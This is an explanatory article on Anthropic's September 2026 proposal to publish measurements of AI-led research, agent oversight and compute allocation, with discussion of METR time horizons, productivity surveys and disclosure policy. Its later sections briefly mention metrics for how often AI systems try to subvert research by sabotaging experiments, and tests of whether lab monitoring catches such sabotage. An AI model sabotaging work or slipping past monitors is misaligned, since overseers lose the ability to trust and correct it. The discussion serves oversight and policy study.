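# Anthropic's case for public visibility into AI development inside frontier labs

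## What did Anthropic propose in September 2026?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, is one of a small group of frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. On 17 September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post presents three measurements of Anthropic's own work on new models and proposes them as a way for the public to follow development inside such labs. Anthropic explains in the post's one-line summary that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

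The first measurement is the share of AI research and development done by AI rather than people. The second is how well Anthropic can oversee the AI agents working on its systems and intervene in what they do. The third is how the company divides its computing power. On the first measurement, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story from the same day, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development inside the company, on a scale devised by the nonprofit Epoch AI.

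The post is on the website of the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads its staff of engineers, economists and social scientists. The Institute took in three existing teams: one stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of what they can do, one studies how people use AI, and one tracks AI's effect on jobs and the economy. Anthropic says the Institute's advantage is access to information that only the builders of frontier systems have, and promises to report it candidly. The Institute is part of the company it reports on, which is a reason for some caution. In the September post, "we" refers to Anthropic, and the commitments are the company's.

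Anthropic (2026) had already raised the question behind the measurements in a research agenda of 7 May, which listed "telemetry" for AI research among the Institute's topics. The company asked how to measure the overall speed of AI research and development, and whether such figures might give early warning that AI had begun to improve itself.

### What a lab does between two releases

People outside a lab see its releases, such as new models, test scores and documents about risks. Between releases, the lab does AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making new models, from ideas and experiments to code, training and testing. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the infrastructure and monitor training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret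 the results and pick the next idea to try. Favaro and Clark write that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that in between a lab scales something up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again.

Training a large model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Both stages, and the many smaller trial runs before them, need compute, the computing power labs use to train, run and study their models. Labs also need compute to serve customers. A lab has a limited supply, so how it divides its compute shows a good deal about its priorities.

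Labs also use their models internally for their own work, including models they have not released. In the June report, a chart of the code that Anthropic's staff produced marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release.

Agents now do much of this internal work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next step. In an everyday example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says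 such work would normally take two or three days.

A person still chose the problem in that case. In June Anthropic judged that Claude could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but remained well behind them at choosing goals. This is why the word "leads" matters so much in the September figure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, distinguishes collaborating from leading by who makes the consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research.

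If AI systems took over those decisions as well, they could build more capable successors, which would then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement, though people at Anthropic have not always used the term in the same sense. In June, Favaro and Clark defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that the company had not reached that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to mean AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible if a process that needs no human is called *full* recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was not operating fully autonomously in any part of the work it measured, so the 26% figure describes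 recursive self-improvement in the looser sense.

Amodei's essay argued for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. That summer, about 1,337 AI company employees, by the count in Clark's newsletter, had already asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

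### What Anthropic asked for

Readers of the coverage may be unsure whether Anthropic published figures about itself, offered other labs a method, or called for compulsory disclosure, each of which would commit different people to different things. Wheatley, for instance, describes quantities that "should be measured" to make a slowdown possible, then reports that Anthropic is already measuring them.

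Anthropic published figures that it presents as a snapshot from inside the company, and it expects the numbers to shift if labs coordinate on pacing. KSL adds that the company will publish the measures regularly. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and expects them to monitor metrics like these. Together, these steps would produce a series of figures over time that outsiders could check. For now, both regular publication and outside evaluation depend on Anthropic keeping its word, because no other party to the arrangement can enforce them.

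Anthropic was less explicit about offering its method to other labs. It called the measurements tools and wrote that they would help the public track development "inside frontier AI labs", in the plural. But it defined the oversight measurement by the actions that agents take on Anthropic's systems, and the snapshot describes one company. Wheatley, rather than Anthropic, wrote that the company had detailed its exact methods so that other frontier labs could take the same measurements. That seems a fair reading of why a company would explain its methods. Other labs can still ignore the methods, or adopt only the one that makes them look good.

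The closest Anthropic came to a request is a passage that Wheatley quotes. The company wrote that while the world considers pacing, "we" should make every effort to bring the public's knowledge as close as possible to the labs' own. It said this would take better measurement of AI development, public reports of the results, and a chance for society to choose what to do with them. Anthropic didn't define "we" in the passage, though only the labs have the information to report. Nor did it set a deadline or mention a regulator or law. Read literally, the passage is a request for a practice of measuring and reporting, and Anthropic supplied its own numbers as a first example.

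In his essay five days earlier, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. If evaluators at every lab monitored the kinds of figures that Anthropic expects its own to monitor, that requirement would let a few outsiders at each lab see those figures. Whether the public also saw them would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

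### From June to December 2026

The September post was one of a series of publications over about six months, most of them from Anthropic.

- June: Favaro and Clark published their report on AI building itself. Anthropic disclosed in it that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. It also argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that a credible slowdown would need labs to be able to verify each other's conduct.

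- 12 September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The plan in it has three steps: embedded evaluators at each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

- 17 September: Anthropic published the three measurements. A day earlier OpenAI had announced that it would begin issuing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI, and had disclosed six cases.

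- 5 November: The independent evaluator METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes them, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. That is a figure about speed, whereas the 26% is about who does the work, and neither can stand in for the other. Readers could not see all the grounds for the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

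- November: Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of development so that AI could not reach full recursive self-improvement, and it would provide for pacing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

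- November and December: OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged a kind of figure that was not among the September three. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each lab commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models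 learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

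## What can outsiders see of AI development today?

Labs publish a good deal about their models, and outside groups test the models once they get access. The premise of Anthropic's September post, that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs, is therefore not literally true. But most of this evidence concerns finished models, and the post is about the work that produces them.

### Benchmarks, system cards and outside tests

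Benchmark scores are the most plentiful public evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model the code of a real open-source program and a real bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes the program's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to roughly the maximum in two years, as Anthropic noted in its June report, *When AI builds itself*. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the two years before, which outsiders can calculate without a lab's internal records.

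Outsiders can also check whether models with high scores do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

Labs also publish system cards, which report tests of a model's abilities and risks. Some cards contain facts about the lab itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about the end of September 2026, included an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. A card for one of the company's Haiku models gave a factor of about 1.7.

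Outsiders sometimes review risk reports, in which labs assess the catastrophic risks their models pose. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month. So when a lab agrees, a few outsiders see models before the public does.

### METR's time horizons

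METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, most often in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and measures the task's length as the average time of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

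The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

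METR updated the measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on new and harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, horizons reached 27 hours, up from a best of about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Some coverage was less precise, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report of tasks that take a person about a work week, though 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

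METR also wrote in its post's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that its tests include too few tasks that the latest models can't do. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more, but METR acknowledged that few tasks in the suite were beyond the latest models. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to pin down the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. METR estimated that length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times for the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

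Longer tasks raise the limit of what can be measured, but a skilled person may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Scoring is also difficult. A computer can check whether code runs faster more easily than whether a research idea was worth having, and METR's update included some tasks of the harder kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on hard-to-score work, but the measurement is weakest for choosing what to work on, the part of AI research over which people have kept the most control.

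*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

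Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples in time horizon mean equal progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On this evidence, outsiders know the recent pace of improvement fairly well but should treat any single figure, including 27 hours, as a rough estimate.

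### What tests of public models leave out

METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR often has to restart it when something breaks. In the spring of 2026, the list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The larger delay comes before release. Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because its dates are known:

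- March 2026: Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about how much more they produced with the model. They were already using it in their work.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Even then the general public could not use it, as the AI safety group Redwood Research noted in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published that month.
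- 8 May: METR added a time horizon for an early version. The result was "at least" 16 hours, the most its tasks could measure.

At least five weeks passed between the staff's use of Mythos Preview and METR's published figure, and that figure was only a lower bound. A delay of that length can matter when models are improving quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart of capability scores that they rose about 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months. The comparison is rough because the scores are read off a graph by eye, but it suggests that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of where outsiders would have expected it from the earlier trend.

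Missing models can also hide a change in the trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding Anthropic's internal models to the chart rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up to about 1.9. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that labs run their models with vastly more compute than customers do (Wildeford's loose figure is 10,000 times), so a lab can get more out of the same model. A test of one agent on one task won't show what thousands of agents do together.

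Benchmark scores also don't show how a lab made its progress. A higher score could come from more compute, from better training methods that people devised, or from AI doing more of the research, and only the last is direct evidence that AI is building AI. Epoch AI observed that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that these changes contributed, but the timing doesn't show how much of the progress came from people and how much from AI. Anthropic conceded in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

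### The figures Anthropic published in June

*When AI builds itself* supplied some of that evidence three months before the September measurements. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had previously put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative even for merged code, because its records miss some of what Claude wrote and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. The figure is probably sound as a share of lines of code, but it doesn't show who decided what to build.

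Output per person rose as well. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The report's introduction compares with 2021 to 2025 instead, which is a slightly different baseline because output was already climbing in 2025.) Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity over quality. Anthropic also reported that human review had become a bottleneck, which is another reason for doubt, since code doesn't speed up work while it waits for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* called the productivity gains stark and gave the eightfold figure without the caveat.

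Anthropic also reported tests that come closer to research. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautioned that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much.

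In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

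The evidence on research judgment is harder to interpret. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That second result is in a footnote, and a reader who misses it will greatly overestimate Claude's research judgment.

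Outsiders learned more from this than they could have from any benchmark, but they had to take it on trust because Anthropic selected the sessions, ran the tests and used its own model as the judge.

### The dispute over the fourfold gain

The most disputed figure came from the March 2026 poll, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic first published the estimate in the model's system card in April and called it consistent with its own experience of the model. Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell what the number meant. The card gave almost no details of the survey, and Anthropic had not said how much it trusted the result.

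"Four times more productive" can mean several things. It might mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. Redwood Research calls this serial labor acceleration. It might mean that AI helps as much as a workforce four times larger, which is a weaker claim because people working in parallel have to coordinate and can't always divide a problem. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still if some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick.

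Redwood Research showed how much depends on the definition with a simple model of AI progress. Suppose that *L* is the factor by which staff speed up and that the compute available for experiments stays the same. Research on better methods then speeds up by about *L* to the power 0.55. The exponent is below one because researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. Better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress in this model, and larger training runs for the other third. The overall speed-up is therefore roughly:

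(2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

If *L* is 4, AI progress as a whole goes about 1.75 times faster. Redwood Research guessed that *L* was about 1.55, which gives less than 1.2 under the same formula, though it considered any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as dramatic acceleration, and 1.75 is close to that while 1.2 is far below it. If the fourfold figure had been true in the strong sense, Redwood would have cut its median forecast for full parity between AI and human researchers from five years to two and a half.

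The system card also stated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one observed. Redwood Research found this hard to believe if "uplift" meant serial acceleration, since by its own model about 5.3 would be enough. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to state the company's view precisely. If the survey was quick and shouldn't be relied on, Redwood wanted Anthropic to say so instead. It thought it would be better still for an outside party to run such surveys, with the same questions at every lab.

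Anthropic has since partly answered this by discussing the survey's method in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, and by clarifying the question in the June report. Staff had compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. This excludes extra work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still considered the overall claim plausible, but said the true gain was probably "somewhat lower" because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

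This is a real improvement on April, but "somewhat lower" than four could still mean three or two, which imply quite different rates of progress in Redwood Research's model. The same difficulty now applies to newer models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12 times. Cotra thinks a figure around 10 would fit METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, but stresses that the calculation is very uncertain. Outsiders need to know the exact question behind the new number, as they did for the old one.

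### How far the premise is true

The best test of whether outsiders were missing something important came in November. Within days of METR's assessment inside Anthropic, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the amount of acceleration due to AI very unexpected. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now all of them thought this likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They follow public evidence on AI for a living, and one report should not have moved them so far if that evidence had already shown them the pace inside Anthropic.

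Mowshowitz argues instead that anyone who made a major revision in November had been misreading the evidence, because the labs' own statements and the public trend already pointed to a large speed-up, and Anthropic had put a figure of at least 1.5 on it in a system card about six weeks earlier. His argument has some merit, but a company's estimate of itself is weaker evidence than an outside assessment, particularly when the models behind it are not public, so the forecasters were right to give METR's finding more weight.

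So Anthropic's premise is too strong about capabilities, because outsiders can measure what a released model does, often within weeks, and can follow the trend over years. It is also too strong about the labs' internal work. Anthropic itself had published a good deal by September, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google have since released data on how their staff use AI. The premise holds for the most capable models during the weeks or months when only a lab's employees have them, and for how much of the progress comes from AI. On both, outsiders learn what a lab chooses to tell them, when it chooses, and usually in terms it has defined. Even METR, after eleven weeks inside, could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as removing information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable,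 and it means some information would stay hidden even if every lab wanted to be open.

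## Why does Anthropic say the public should know more?

Anthropic argued for publication in only a few sentences at the start and end of its September post. Anthropic wrote that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, that the world is considering slowing this down, and that "the public needs more information". A reader has to fill in some of the steps from the company's June report, *When AI builds itself*, and from the passages that Wheatley quotes. In full, the argument is roughly this:

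1. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI.
2. That work could outrun people's ability to oversee it.
3. Society is considering whether to slow frontier development.
4. To decide well, society needs facts that only the labs have.
5. The decision belongs to society and not to the labs alone.

Conclusion: labs should make the gap between what they know and what the public knows as small as possible.

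The first four premises are mostly factual, though "decide well" and any view of how much oversight is enough involve judgment. The claim that the decision belongs to society is about values. Anthropic assumes it when it writes, in a passage Wheatley quotes, of "giving society an opportunity to decide" how to use the information. Anthropic comes closer to stating it directly in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), where co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". This is a stronger claim than saying that publication is useful, because an obligation to the public would still apply when publication wasn't useful.

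### How well the premises hold up

Few people dispute that AI now does more of the work. On Anthropic's scale, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to IT之家's Chinese news summary of the post, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

The premise about oversight is less certain. It rests on the bottleneck Anthropic described in a June report, that AI writes code faster than people can review it. The report quotes an employee who said of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A lab in this position can wait for its reviewers, let code through with less review, or have AI do the reviewing too. Anthropic has partly done the last, and a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change to the company's codebase. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs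 behind past incidents on Claude's website.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats automation's effect on oversight as an open question. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much people achieve. Automation could widen the gap, because AI produces more code and experiments per hour and a lab may employ fewer people to check them. People who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But automation could also narrow the gap, because researchers who hand over routine tasks have more time for oversight, agents leave extensive logs, and a lab can monitor agents continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

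So AI research could outpace oversight, but it is not certain that it will. This uncertainty helps Anthropic's case, because there would be less reason to measure the gap between them if everyone already knew which way it was moving.

People are also considering a slowdown. Besides Amodei's own call and the AI employees' letter in July, some work is aimed directly at government. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the Institute for Progress think tank. They start from the employees' letter, which they read as claiming, among other things, that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI R&D.

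Anthropic isn't neutral about whether to slow AI development. In June it wrote that slowing down, if this could be done effectively, would "likely be a good thing", in a passage that The Next Web quoted. This doesn't weaken the case for informing people, but it is a reason to look at which facts the company chose to report. All three September measurements concern how fast AI development is going and how well people control it, not what society would lose by waiting, such as medical advances that arrive later. Outsiders can study those losses without a lab's help, but Anthropic's figures alone cover only one side of the decision.

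Anthropic's premise that only labs have the facts has independent support. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for understanding or forecasting automated AI R&D. The available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CSET is less confident that more facts would settle the matter. It expects new evidence to be hard to interpret, and thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself extremely fast, may be difficult to detect or rule out before it happens.

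### Does the conclusion follow?

Anthropic wrote that "we" should do "everything possible to minimize the gap". The premises support a more modest conclusion, that whoever decides about the pace of AI should have the facts relevant to that decision.

Labs know things the public doesn't need to know to decide whether they should slow down, such as how to train a frontier model. The argument supports publishing a fact only if it could reasonably change someone's view about the pace of development. Anthropic leaves it to society to decide how to use its figures, so readers still have to work out whether 26% is a reason to slow down, or whether it would take 60% or 100%. People who disagree about this could read the same figure every quarter without getting closer to a decision.

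The wording also moves from "society" to "the public". Legislators and officials often decide on society's behalf using information most citizens never see, so the claim that everyone should have the facts in this case needs a further argument.

Anthropic does not act on the literal conclusion either. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), published four weeks after the measurements, explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands, whereas the concern in September was the public's understanding.

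These aims are compatible, and combining them gives a better position than the September wording. Labs should publish the facts that bear on the decision unless publication would do more harm than good, in which case someone independent should see them instead. This version does follow from the premises. It also narrows the dispute to which figures should be released and who should see them.

### Who should see which figures?

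Anthropic wrote in September that its measurements would give the public, third parties and governments better visibility. These audiences can use the same measurement in very different ways.

The public includes journalists, academics, forecasters and critics as well as voters. They can compare a figure with last quarter's or with what a company's executives have claimed, and they can put pressure on the company or on lawmakers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an example. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose investigative work on AI safety Amodei has praised, included the 26% figure in a list of nine points against Anthropic, along with its in-house chip team and its deals for $500 billion of compute. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. (Claude did the work before that call, but Anthropic published the figure five days after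 it.) By Mowshowitz's account, the two disagreed about what the number meant for Anthropic's sincerity, but neither disputed the number. If society is going to decide about pace, it will probably do much of that through disputes like this one. But no one outside Anthropic, including Calvin, could use the published figure to check how the company had arrived at it, and no one outside could make the company do anything.

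Chan and colleagues list some decisions policymakers may face: what labs should have to report, whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI R&D, and where to set regulatory thresholds. They recommend that governments build systems for *confidential* reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider several figures promising for this, including how far labs use AI in high-stakes decisions, how labs distribute compute, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, for instance by sabotaging an experiment.

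An industry total protects individual labs, but it can hide the most important information, such as whether one lab is far ahead of the others. If three labs report that AI leads 10%, 10% and 70% of their research, the average is 30%, the same as if each had reported 30%. Totals may also fail to keep each lab's figure secret, because there are so few frontier labs. If only two labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

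Confidential reporting also leaves the public unable to tell whether a government has the figures or has ignored them. A lab that deals with one government may not deal with another, whereas publication at least gives every government the same numbers. On 9 September, eight days before the measurements appeared, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Testing a model is different from reporting figures about a lab, but the episode shows how much a government without legal power over a company depends on the company's cooperation.

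Auditors can check how a lab arrived at a number by going through raw records, talking to staff and asking what the lab left out. A company that chooses its own auditors could choose lenient ones, so the public has to know what makes an auditor trustworthy. In September more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape* (Linford, 2026) lists them: the lab must not own the evaluator, pay must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must have the same access as the lab's own staff. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

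An auditor doesn't decide how fast AI should progress, and the public learns only what the auditor is free to publish, which can leave out important information. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

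Confidential reporting would satisfy most of Anthropic's argument. If the worry is that AI research will advance faster than oversight, a competent auditor with the power to raise an alarm would help more than a published percentage. If decision-makers lack facts, a private report to the right government office would supply them. The case for publication depends instead on the premise that the decision belongs to society, because people need some of the facts to take part in a decision or to judge the officials who make it for them. In his November essay, Amodei adds the practical argument that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public improves the quality of society's oversight.

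Even so, this supports publishing only what the public can use. A voter can use the trend in AI's share of research, but has little use for a list of the attacks that get past a lab's monitoring. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of the metrics they propose, and their ratings fit this division. They rate scores on tests of AI research ability as low in sensitivity. They rate experiments on whether a lab's monitoring catches an AI that researchers have told to sabotage its work as low to moderate, and note that overall results reveal less than breakdowns that expose particular methods of attack.

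### Would publication help rivals?

Anthropic itself has made the case that openness can speed up the race, since this was the reason it gave for redacting METR's November assessment. It could happen in two ways. A disclosure might teach rivals something, such as which training method works. It might also change what they want to do. A lab that learns that a competitor's AI leads a quarter of its research may decide to automate faster. (Anthropic's statement doesn't distinguish the two, and the point about motivation is an inference from how competitors tend to behave.)

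The worry about teaching rivals is serious for detailed evidence but weak for the September figures, because knowing that Claude leads 26% of the work doesn't help another company get its own model to do the same. The worry about motivation is harder to dismiss, but one lab's openness can also prompt another's. Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share data like OpenAI's pretraining loss curve, and said he was "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's. This is only one case, and the two companies were already discussing how to slow down.

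Amodei makes a broader version of this reply, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that if one company adopts a responsible practice and gains from it, others will copy it. As evidence, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the theory. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

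The risk from publishing coarse figures seems small. Competitors can already use Anthropic's public models and read the charts it published in June, so one more percentage is unlikely to change their plans much. This reasoning doesn't apply to a detailed account of which research tasks Claude does best and how the company organizes them.

### Trade secrets and security

Labs have a legitimate interest in keeping some things private. In October, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material, which is a little awkward because the division of compute was one of the three measurements it had published in September. The two positions are consistent if a company publishes shares and keeps totals private. The share of compute that goes to training doesn't reveal how many chips the company has or what it pays for them.

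The company also decides what counts as a secret, which is a harder problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers then know how far to trust the conclusion, even if they can't see the reasons for it.

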